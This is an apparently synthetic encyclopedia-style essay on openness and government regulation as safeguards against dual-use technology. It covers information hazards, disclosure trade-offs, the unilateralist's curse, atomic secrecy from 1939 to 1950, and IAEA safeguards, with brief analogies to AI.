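# Openness and Government Regulation as Safeguards Against Dangerous AI and Other Dual-Use Technology

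## What openness and regulation are meant to do

Dual-use technology is knowledge or equipment that can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and a virologist's methods for studying how a disease spreads could help someone else make it spread faster. Since the 1940s, scientists, governments and companies have argued over two safeguards against the harmful uses, most recently for advanced AI. One is openness, which means doing the work in public so that outsiders can spot dangers and nobody can prepare a catastrophe in private. The other is government regulation, under which the state bans the most dangerous work, sets conditions on the rest and punishes violations.

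Both safeguards depend on information, but the information that lets an outsider detect a danger may also let that outsider reproduce it.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two of the leading AI companies, announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They had told the US government, and they urged everyone to move to newer encryption standards that do not share the weaknesses. They withheld their methods and even the exact timing of the discoveries. Full publication would have let any cryptographer check the findings, but it would also have given thieves the methods. Saying little also did harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the week before the announcement, when mixed messages from government and industry left even security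 experts struggling to judge the threat and cryptocurrency prices plunged.

Full transparency means making everything about a technology public, including its designs, code, data, purposes and incidents. Restricted disclosure means giving information to regulators, inspectors or affected parties but not to the public, which is roughly what the two companies did with the details. In regulation, verification means checking by inspection, measurement or records whether a party keeps to a rule, and licensing means requiring a government permit before an activity may begin.

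Some fields define "dual use" more narrowly. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe use it for technology with both civilian and military applications, which still includes nearly everything. Even a net for clearing debris from orbit looks much like a weapon for taking down satellites. Biologists worry at least as much about terrorists as about armies. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), US government advisers recognised that almost all life sciences research could count as dual use, so they created a smaller category, "dual use research of concern", for work whose results others could directly misapply to threaten health, crops, the environment or security.

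### Open about what, and to whom

A laboratory can publish its science, meaning how something works in general, while keeping its designs secret. It can also announce what its product can do, describe its safety measures, or report its accidents. These disclosures help different people. A report of a laboratory leak is valuable to the neighbours and the regulator, and it usually gives an attacker very little. A blueprint is much more useful to an attacker than to the neighbours or the regulator. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the example of a uranium centrifuge, whose design does not help anyone build a better bunker.

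It is harder to judge whether disclosing capabilities and safety measures does more good than harm. News that an AI model can find holes in encryption warns defenders, but rivals also learn from it that the search is worth funding. Publishing a safeguard can also help people evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, an AI model that researchers built to write fake news for study. When the researchers used a detector to filter out the articles it could recognise, the remaining articles were harder to detect. Anyone with a copy of the detector could do the same.

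Who receives information matters as much as what is disclosed. Publishing it lets the public put pressure on a company or a ministry, but criminals can read it too. Inspectors can see secrets without publishing them, if the inspected party trusts them. Disclosure to rival states is the most difficult. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that an inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping its promise without making the state easier to attack. Inspectors who visit a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons also learn the layout of the base. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements, so no agreement is possible even though both sides would benefit from one. Between the world wars, the great powers' most successful arms limits covered only the building of large warships, which spies could count reliably, so no state had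 to admit inspectors.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology make this bargain worse. If its military versions look like civilian ones, inspectors have to look more closely. If it is deeply integrated into both the armed forces and the economy, inspectors see more than they need to. Across twenty-four military technologies, they found that states did not reach agreements on almost all of those with both properties, including drones and cyber weapons. A commentary in War on the Rocks applies the argument to AI and adds that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it, whereas a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no such reason for restraint. Asking rival states to be open with each other, as the physicist Niels Bohr proposed in response to the atomic bomb, is therefore asking for much more than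 openness towards one's own regulator.

### When a true fact does harm

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread of true information. He distinguished several forms. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard, because it gives an attacker the details they lack. The general idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb was an idea hazard, because a capable physicist could work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a fact that is already public and so shows an adversary where to look. As an example, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) report in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

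Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. Clumsy suppression also draws attention to the information. In the 1980s, the British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former spy, made it a bestseller. Secrecy also benefits the people who hold the secrets. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that access to classified information is the main source of power for many insiders.

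Lewis and colleagues describe a case in which well-meant secrecy seems to have done harm. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They withheld the genetic sequence, with the journal's agreement, because no effective antitoxin was known. But this also kept most other laboratories from working on a remedy or checking the claim. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. The restriction had delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than believed.

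There are many options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing the broad insights of risk studies widely and keeping detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. But whoever decides what to withhold is often the party with something to hide. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee with an independent safety reviewer decide, and that a public log record what kind of material the committee withheld, who signed the decision, and when they will review it. That would make abuse of secrecy easier to challenge, but adversaries could use the log to identify which projects produced something worth hiding, which is Bostrom's point about advertising.

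### The calculation

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asked when telling people about a weakness makes them safer, and later writers have framed the question the same way. In general, disclosure helps when defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Shevlane and Dafoe break this down into more specific factors, most of which concern who already knows about the weakness, how soon others would find out anyway, and whether anyone can put a defence in place in time.

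Publication most helps attackers who can apply the knowledge but could not have found it themselves, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A great power with its own research institutes may discover the fact unaided, and an amateur may be unable to use it. Lewis and colleagues argue that there is little point in hiding a discovery if the likely attackers are a few sophisticated organisations that could easily make it themselves. But if the likely attackers are a large number of unskilled people, even an easy discovery may be worth withholding, because many of them would never make it.

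Defences vary just as much. A software company can often repair a flaw in weeks and send the repair to every user. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand in every affected building.

Suppose a laboratory finds a flaw in the controllers that run the pumps at a country's waterworks. Attackers who know about the flaw can do $10 million of damage a month. A public warning would halve that, because the waterworks could disconnect their pumps from the internet. The manufacturer needs three months to repair the flaw, and attackers would need twelve months to find it on their own. If the laboratory publishes the flaw today, attackers can exploit it for three months at the reduced rate, doing $15 million of damage. If it tells only the manufacturer, the repair is ready nine months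 before attackers would find the flaw, so they do no damage.

If the attackers already know about the flaw, publishing still costs $15 million, but telling only the manufacturer costs $30 million because the waterworks stay connected and suffer three months of damage at the full rate. The result is different if the attackers need a year to find the flaw but no repair exists, and the manufacturer must spend ten years replacing every pump. Publishing today then costs $5 million a month for 120 months, or $600 million. Withholding the warning until the attackers find the flaw costs the same monthly amount for 108 months, or $540 million, so secrecy prevents one year's damage out of ten.

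Much of this depends on how long others would take to rediscover a finding, which is the number a laboratory is worst placed to know. In the encryption case, two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that a third could do so soon, at least if the weaknesses were the same. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves pointed out that there are also laboratories outside the United States.

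Shevlane and Dafoe choose to consider only how publication affects deliberate misuse, so a publication that fails their test might still be worthwhile for its benefits to medicine, economic growth or public control of science. They also reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same result. They think a researcher should ask what decision would be right for the whole field.

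### Several laboratories, one secret

Several laboratories often hold the same result, and the result stays secret only as long as all of them keep it secret. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, described how, when many actors can each release something, the one that most underestimates the harm decides for all. They called this the unilateralist's curse. It can occur even when everyone is acting for the common good and they disagree only about what that requires.

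Suppose that *n* laboratories hold a result that ought to stay private, and that each wrongly releases it with probability *p*. One laboratory keeps quiet with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them keep quiet with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one releases is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 10%, the chance that at least one of five laboratories releases the result is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With twenty laboratories, it is about 88%. The formula assumes that laboratories make mistakes independently, but real laboratories hire from the same universities and read the same papers, so their mistakes will overlap. If all five always judged alike, the chance would be 10%. The figure for a real field is probably somewhere in between.

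Bostrom and colleagues offer the hydrogen bomb as a possible example. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known its mechanism, and each had decided not to reveal it. Then staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced it together and published it because they believed secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy.

One remedy is for each actor to demand stronger evidence before acting. In a simple version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, an actor who is alone should go ahead whenever the estimated value of the project is above zero. With two actors, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, for an estimate above 1, where 1 is the typical size of an error. Another remedy is to let one party decide for everybody. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person choose, would remove the extra chances for error, and a law can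 do the same. A national law, however, leaves the same problem between countries, because the country most optimistic about the project will be the one to allow it. The curse can also work in reverse. Where everyone has to agree, the most pessimistic party decides, as when one permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution that the others support.

Whistleblowers are the obvious objection to a rule of deferring to one's peers. Such a rule would have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret US government history of the Vietnam War, since most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may more readily remember leaks that turned out well, and that the imagined vote could include outsiders. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes the opposite view and says that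 people bring up the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from acting.

Much of this disagreement goes away once the kind of information being leaked is clear. Ellsberg revealed what a government had done and known, not how to build a weapon. The curse is worst for designs, which nobody can take back once they are out. When the secret is an accident or misconduct, everyone else may need a single person who is willing to speak.

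### What a regulator has to see, and has to be able to do

Regulation depends on some openness, though it is sometimes presented as the alternative. A government has to know that an activity exists to license it, and has to hear about accidents to withdraw a licence over them. The National Academies judged that the American record on laboratory safety appeared solid, but noted that the full extent of the lapses was difficult to determine because the country had no uniform reporting system. Outsiders cannot distinguish a safe system from one that does not count its accidents. The federal advisory board on biosecurity reviewed only six worrying manuscripts between 2005 and 2012. Some people took the low number to mean that there was little to worry about, and others thought dangerous work was going unnoticed. Journals did not collect the figures that could have settled the question.

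The regulator needs this information, but the public doesn't have to see any of it. Those who hold it may have good reasons to withhold it, since a report can become evidence in a lawsuit. Participants in the workshop on AI risk modelling suggested legal protection for companies that report risks early. That protection would need limits, or a company could escape blame for almost anything by reporting it first.

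Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they see. In 2005 the same American advisory board examined a paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. The board read the whole paper, approved its publication and recommended changes to the text. *Science* published it without those changes, which the board could not require because its role was only to advise.

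Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control makes the same point in algebra. A state that arms in secret pays a cost, *k*, and succeeds in any one period with probability *λ*. Success becomes visible at once. If the attempt fails, the other side still notices it with probability *τ*. The total chance of exposure is therefore *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*). Leaving aside the discount for time, the state keeps its promise if

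[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ expected gain from cheating − *k*,

where *S* is the most that the other side can offer as a reward for compliance and take away again after exposure. More openness raises *τ*. With *λ* at 10%, an increase in *τ* from 50% to 90% lifts the chance of exposure from 55% to 91%. But the chance is multiplied by *S*, and if the other side cannot or will not take anything away, *S* is in effect zero and perfect monitoring deters nobody.

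Within a country, courts can take away an offender's advantage, and publicity is sometimes enough if customers or voters can act on what they read. When the offender is a state, other states have to do this through sanctions, an arms build-up or war, all of which are expensive for the states that use them.

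## 1939 to 1950: atomic secrecy and plans for an open world

In January 1939 physicists in the United States learned that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction would follow, which might be used in a power station or possibly a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had been worrying about chain reactions since 1933. He had patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard suggested that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction could not work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. They also found secrecy alien to science.

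### The physicists' own censorship

When Szilard asked for secrecy again in 1939, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi pointed out that 10% is not a remote possibility if you may die of it. Szilard and Fermi both thought they were being cautious, Fermi by not making too much of an unproven possibility and Szilard by assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

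By the middle of March, experiments at Columbia had shown that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and his friends then proposed a scheme to other laboratories. Authors would send papers to journals as usual to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them until it was clear that publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to do what the majority wanted. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a group in Washington working on the same problem. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted both that fission could cause a devastating explosion and that the secret could be kept, but he went along with the attempt.

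Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris refused to withhold its results. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team needed to be first in print to raise money for nuclear power. They also did not believe that everyone else would stay silent. Szilard had written in February that a cable might follow, but none came for weeks. Fermi wrote two days after Szilard and did not mention secrecy. Then an American news release wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced the French discovery. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the note convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research programmes.

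This looks like the unilateralist's curse, with one laboratory deciding for all the others, although Joliot's team did not misjudge the danger badly by the standards of the time. They imagined a bomb made of tons of natural uranium, and they were right that nobody would build one soon. Their larger doubt was whether the other laboratories would keep the agreement. Weart thinks they might have found the plan more plausible if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American instead of two little-known refugees.

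A second attempt to restrict publication on fission succeeded in 1940. Szilard withheld his own calculations for a reactor. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that, unknown to Turner, described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of that route because they had not connected their work with fission. Other scientists protested, including some in Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, proposing that a committee of physicists read every paper on fission before it appeared. The committee would send sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers and publish them later with their original dates. Within a few weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, with no government involvement.

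Breit's job was easier than Szilard's had been, because he needed only American editors to agree and German troops were then overrunning France. His plan, like Szilard's, protected the authors' credit. Szilard had also asked for a fund to compensate young physicists, who could not build reputations on unpublished papers.

### What the graphite secret was worth

One of the results withheld in 1940 was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, does this well but was extremely scarce. Graphite, a form of carbon, was the obvious alternative if it absorbed few enough neutrons, and that spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that it did. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost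 his temper, but George Pegram, the head of the department, took Szilard's side.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured the absorption of German graphite and concluded it was too high. The German project settled on heavy water and never obtained enough. Weart wrote that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and *Piles of piles* (2020) also describes Bothe's measurement as an error with profound consequences for the German programme.

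*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes this. Both sides calculated absorption from how far neutrons travelled through a block of graphite and how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Both used a scattering figure about a fifth too low, which made the absorption come out too high. Bothe obtained 9.2 millibarns, the unit physicists use for the chance of absorption, for his graphite. With modern data, his measurement gives 7.7. A German colleague had calculated that a chain reaction could tolerate at most 7.8, so even with the corrected figure a reactor would have had to be impractically large. The corresponding figures are 4.1 for the graphite in Fermi's first working reactor and about 3.2 for pure carbon.

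Much of the difference was due to boron, a strong absorber that contaminated the German graphite. Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen found it within months of Bothe's experiment. In its review of February 1942, the German army acknowledged the impurity but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, had stopped in January 1940, and its steelworks needed all the coke they could get. The Americans had also struggled with boron, and overcame it mainly because they found in the winter of 1941–42 that a Pennsylvania company was using an exceptionally pure coke.

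If Park and colleagues are right, the secret probably hindered the German project much less than the older account suggests. The Germans would have learned from Fermi's number that pure carbon absorbs few neutrons, which Werner Heisenberg had already predicted in 1939, but they would still have lacked pure carbon. At most, they might have started looking for some a year earlier. The secrecy may also have misled the Allies. French physicists who fled to England in 1940 favoured heavy water, and the British followed them in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice.

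Secrecy inside the German project also did some damage. The army sent reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's finding about boron. Park and colleagues calculate that Bothe could have put pure carbon at 5.0 millibarns, almost exactly the value the American project used, if he had had Hanle's result and a better scattering figure. Bothe adopted that figure only in 1944, by averaging measurements from Columbia and Cambridge.

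### Bohr's open world

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and joined the American-British bomb project. In 1944 he raised his concerns about what would follow the war with Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt. In *Open Letter to the United Nations*, Bohr (1950) published long extracts from the memoranda he had written for American leaders, so readers can follow his argument as it changed.

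In July 1944, Niels Bohr believed that the American lead would not last. The project was immense, but it had proved smaller than its planners expected, and researchers kept finding easier ways to make the explosive material. He thought other industrial countries would therefore be able to follow. If they prepared in secret, each would have to fear what the others were doing, and the resulting competition would threaten everyone long after any protection from the American lead had ended.

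Publishing the science would not be enough to prevent this, because a country could still build its factories in secret. In March 1945 Bohr wrote that safety required both universal access to scientific discoveries and international supervision of every major technical enterprise, industrial or military. He thought supervision was feasible because making the explosive material takes such distinctive effort that supervisors with a right of entry could recognise it. No government would accept such intrusion unless all of them were guaranteed common security in return.

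Bohr wanted the United States, as the leading power, to approach other governments before it had finished the bomb. It could ask each government what it would be willing to do if physics, whose outline everybody knew, led to such a weapon, and asking this would not give anything away. The answers would help each government judge how sincere the others were. Bohr warned that if the Americans delayed, especially until competing preparations were well advanced, the approach might have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion", to which no great nation would submit.

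Neither Roosevelt nor Churchill made the approach. By May 1948, when talks at the United Nations had produced nothing, Bohr was urging the American government to offer openness by itself, as a first step. Under his proposal, each country would give the others whatever information they wanted about conditions and developments within its borders. He thought the offer would do good even if the Soviet Union rejected it, because a government that refused would be admitting that its cause could not bear examination. He made the case publicly in June 1950.

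In 1944 Bohr had said that states would hardly consider such openness without a guarantee of security. Four years later he was asking for openness first, to create the confidence on which a guarantee would depend. This order was difficult for a closed country, which would give up more than an open one. Bohr conceded that removing barriers would require greater changes in countries that had built new social systems in seclusion, by which he clearly meant the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman's problem, that whatever reassures a rival may also show it where to attack, was especially serious for the Soviet Union because only the United States had atomic bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, also point out that Bohr's 1944 memorandum did not explain how control would proceed by stages, how anyone would verify compliance, or what would happen to existing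 weapons and raw materials.

### Why inspectors would not be enough

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to work out a practical scheme for international control. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, was its leading physicist. Their report, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

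The consultants began with the idea that most people had after Hiroshima, which was that nations would promise not to make bombs and international inspectors would check. After some weeks they unanimously rejected it as a sole safeguard. Much of the work needed to build a reactor is also needed to build a bomb, so an inspector at a working plant would have to judge what its owners intended. They cited an estimate that one type of uranium plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Inspectors would also need to keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anybody else would.

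They also doubted that good scientists would take a job that consisted of looking for evidence of bad faith, and they compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined the squads enforcing Prohibition. Without good scientists, the inspectors would soon fall behind the people they were inspecting, and they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The most serious problem was rivalry. If nations could build up their own stocks of uranium and their own plants, each would suspect its neighbours of planning to cheat and so have a reason to cheat first.

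The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations altogether. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines and run the plants that produced explosive material. It would also do the research on atomic explosives, so that its staff would have interesting work and know at least as much as anyone trying to cheat. Inspection would still be vital, but it would be far simpler. Any uranium mine outside the authority would be illegal, so opening one would be a "red light" in itself, whereas under a mere promise not to make bombs, inspectors would have to judge what the mine's owner planned. The scheme depended on uranium being indispensable and on rich deposits occurring only in particular geological conditions, which meant the authority would not have to watch the whole earth.

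National governments and private firms could keep the safe activities, such as research and medical work with radioactive substances. They could also run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the authority had treated to make it unusable in bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this kind of denaturing is not technically possible, although people believed at the time that it was. Doubts arose almost immediately. Less than two weeks after the report came out, the State Department, in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), announced that it had consulted a group of Manhattan Project scientists about how much safety denaturing offered.

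If the authority collapsed, a country could seize the plants on its soil. The consultants therefore wanted to spread the plants among nations, so that no country would gain a great advantage from a collapse.

The United States would release its secrets in stages. While the United Nations was discussing the plan, it would disclose enough for other governments to judge whether the plan could work. Acheson's committee estimated that this might save up to a year for a country able to build a bomb in five. Once the international authority existed, it would receive most of the remaining science, and when it was ready to run plants, it would learn how to operate them. The design of the bomb would come last. The United States could continue making bombs at first, and the committee let the American government decide when to stop. This restricted disclosure to an international body was more cautious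 than the open world that Bohr wanted.

### Who goes first

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the official American plan on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as quoted by Williams (2005), who describes the plan as revolutionary. Baruch kept the international authority but reduced its role. Private industry would handle mining and refining, and the authority would own or manage only what might threaten world security.

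He also changed how violators would be dealt with. He wanted to abolish the UN Security Council veto in atomic matters so that no great power could shield itself. Punishment was to be immediate and certain, and it might include an atomic attack. Zaidi and Dafoe think the quarrel over the veto probably mattered little strategically, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be the threat of war, which other states could make without a Council vote.

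Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different treaty. Its members would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy any they had within three months. Each country's own laws would set the penalties, and the veto would stay. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of atomic information and oversee compliance. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that at the end of July Gromyko said the Council could impose sanctions too, correcting the impression that he favoured only national action. But he thought that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

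Baruch's plan began with a survey of resources, including the Soviet Union's, before the United States gave up anything comparable. If the process had broken down after that step, the Americans would have kept their bombs and learned about Soviet uranium supplies, and the Soviet Union would have received nothing in return. Gromyko's plan began with the Americans destroying their bombs. If it had broken down there, they would have had no reliable way to know whether a Soviet project was continuing in secret. Each government had reason to prefer no agreement to one that stopped after the first step of the other's plan.

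A government can also replace weapons it has given up more easily than it can take back information it has disclosed. Once the Soviet Union had revealed where its mines were, it could not make the Americans forget. If the United States gave up its bombs, of which it had fewer than twenty even in 1947, its engineers would still know how to build more. The Soviet demand therefore looks a little less extravagant than it did in Washington, though rebuilding would have taken time and the plan offered little warning that rebuilding was necessary.

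Smaller steps might have narrowed the gap. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that the United States disclose information first, in stages, while keeping its bombs. An earlier State Department plan, which American diplomats took to Moscow in December 1945, also had stages but allowed each to begin before the last was complete. Baruch's plan put more of the early risk on the Soviet side. It won ten votes in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

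### Secrecy by law, and the spies

Congress was making atomic secrets harder to share while Baruch was offering to share them under certain conditions. Senator Brien McMahon had introduced a bill for civilian control of atomic energy in December 1945. News of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946, while Congress was still debating it. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August, seven weeks after Baruch's speech.

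The Act established within the United States much of the control that the consultants wanted for the world. It gave a public commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country and close control over its production. It also created the category of "restricted data", which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the commission released it. Such information was secret from the start, whoever discovered it, and officials did not have to mark it as secret. Anyone who disclosed it to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The rule remained in force after the Act, and the government relied on it in 1979 when it tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing its article on the hydrogen bomb.

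The Act also barred the commission from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other nation until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Bohr had wanted openness to come first and help create the safeguards. The ban covered allies, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Britain restarted its own project and tested a bomb in October 1952.

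By then the Soviet Union, the main country the law was meant to keep the secrets from, already had them. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that Toby Ord argued from this spying that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas will leak and rivals will stay close behind.

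The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The test surprised most American intelligence and military planners, even though Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. They had also warned that excessive secrecy could start a race with the Soviet Union. Secrecy may well have slowed the Soviet project somewhat, since Soviet spies did not obtain everything and Soviet engineers still had to build an industry. But it also kept American citizens and British officials from seeing information that Soviet physicists already had.

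### Explaining the failure

Baruch's survey of Soviet resources and his attack on the veto, neither of which was in the consultants' version, gave Moscow easy reasons to refuse. But Gromyko's own proposal suggests that the original report would have fared little better. Gromyko left out international ownership, the centre of the consultants' plan, and was dismissive of the inspection that they also considered vital. Stalin had agreed in December 1945 to the creation of the UN commission, but that committed him only to a study.

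Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. This explanation fits the dispute over first steps well. It would also apply to the Acheson-Lilienthal report, under which the United States would have kept making bombs while the authority was being set up. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the plan with the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from preventing other countries from getting the weapons. The inspection system set up in 1957 left nuclear plants under national control, an arrangement the consultants had thought inspectors alone could never make safe.

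Zaidi and Dafoe think that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the talks fail. The American and Soviet governments had conflicting interests around the world, and their mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946 the Americans had given up hope of agreement and were negotiating for propaganda. The Soviets also wanted propaganda, and information about the American programme. Both countries continued their weapons work throughout the talks.

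That is probably the best account of 1946, but it is hard to prove from one case. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a single large shock might have changed the outcome, which fits poorly with the idea that failure had several sufficient causes. They also had much less historical work to draw on about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Hatz lists excessive secrecy among the reasons support for the plan eroded, and Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can damage both deliberation within governments and trust between them. In this case, though, distrust also led to secrecy, so it is difficult to tell how much of the distrust secrecy caused.

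Bohr's explanation was that the offer came too late. His proposal was also more modest than its reputation. His memoranda asked for access and supervision, not international ownership, though Hatz groups the proposal with the two American plans as a call for nations to surrender the technology to an international organisation. Soviet intelligence already knew about the bomb project in 1944, so Roosevelt would have given away very little by mentioning it to Stalin. But Stalin would also have learned little from the news, and his spies could have checked how much the Americans were leaving out.

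## 1957 to 2026: inspecting nuclear and chemical programmes

Governments could not agree on international ownership of nuclear plants, so they settled for inspection. In 1957 they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna to spread civilian nuclear technology and to check that the countries it helped did not use the technology for weapons. Its inspectors visit plants run by governments and companies and compare their findings with the owners' reports. The agency calls this work safeguards, and people who want an inspection agency for AI often take the IAEA as their model. Since 1997 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has done similar work on chemicals.

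### Counting uranium and plutonium

A government under safeguards declares its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. Each plant keeps accounts, rather as a bank does. At intervals, usually once a year, the operator counts the stock and works out a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Inspectors audit the records, compare them with what other countries report having sent or received, and measure some of the material themselves. Between visits they rely on cameras and seals. Inspectors can tell from a seal whether someone has opened a container, though the seal will not stop anyone determined to open it. While the seals stay intact and the cameras keep recording, the agency has what it calls "continuity of knowledge", and its inspectors do not have to remeasure everything.

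The balance is rarely exactly zero, because no measurement is exact. To decide how much missing material matters, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", which it defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium that makes a bomb work.

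The agency also sets a detection time, the longest that may pass between a diversion of material and its discovery. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency pessimistically assumes that the country has already built secret workshops, practised on dummy components and tested every other part of the bomb, so it lacks only the nuclear material. The detection time is therefore about as long as it takes to turn the material into bomb parts. The agency allows one month for highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for the low-enriched uranium in ordinary reactor fuel. In practice, according to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, it gives the quantity target more weight than the detection time.

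Nuclear material is hardest to account for at large plants. Suppose a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%. The uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the plant's owner could remove enough for a bomb without the accounts looking unusual. Inspectors at such a plant have to rely much more on cameras and on watching the process as it runs.

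### What states agreed to, and who sees the results

Most countries accept these inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Every other member gave up the right to have nuclear weapons and agreed to safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return it kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, with help from the countries that already had it. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined. By June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, though the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their plants to offer for inspection.

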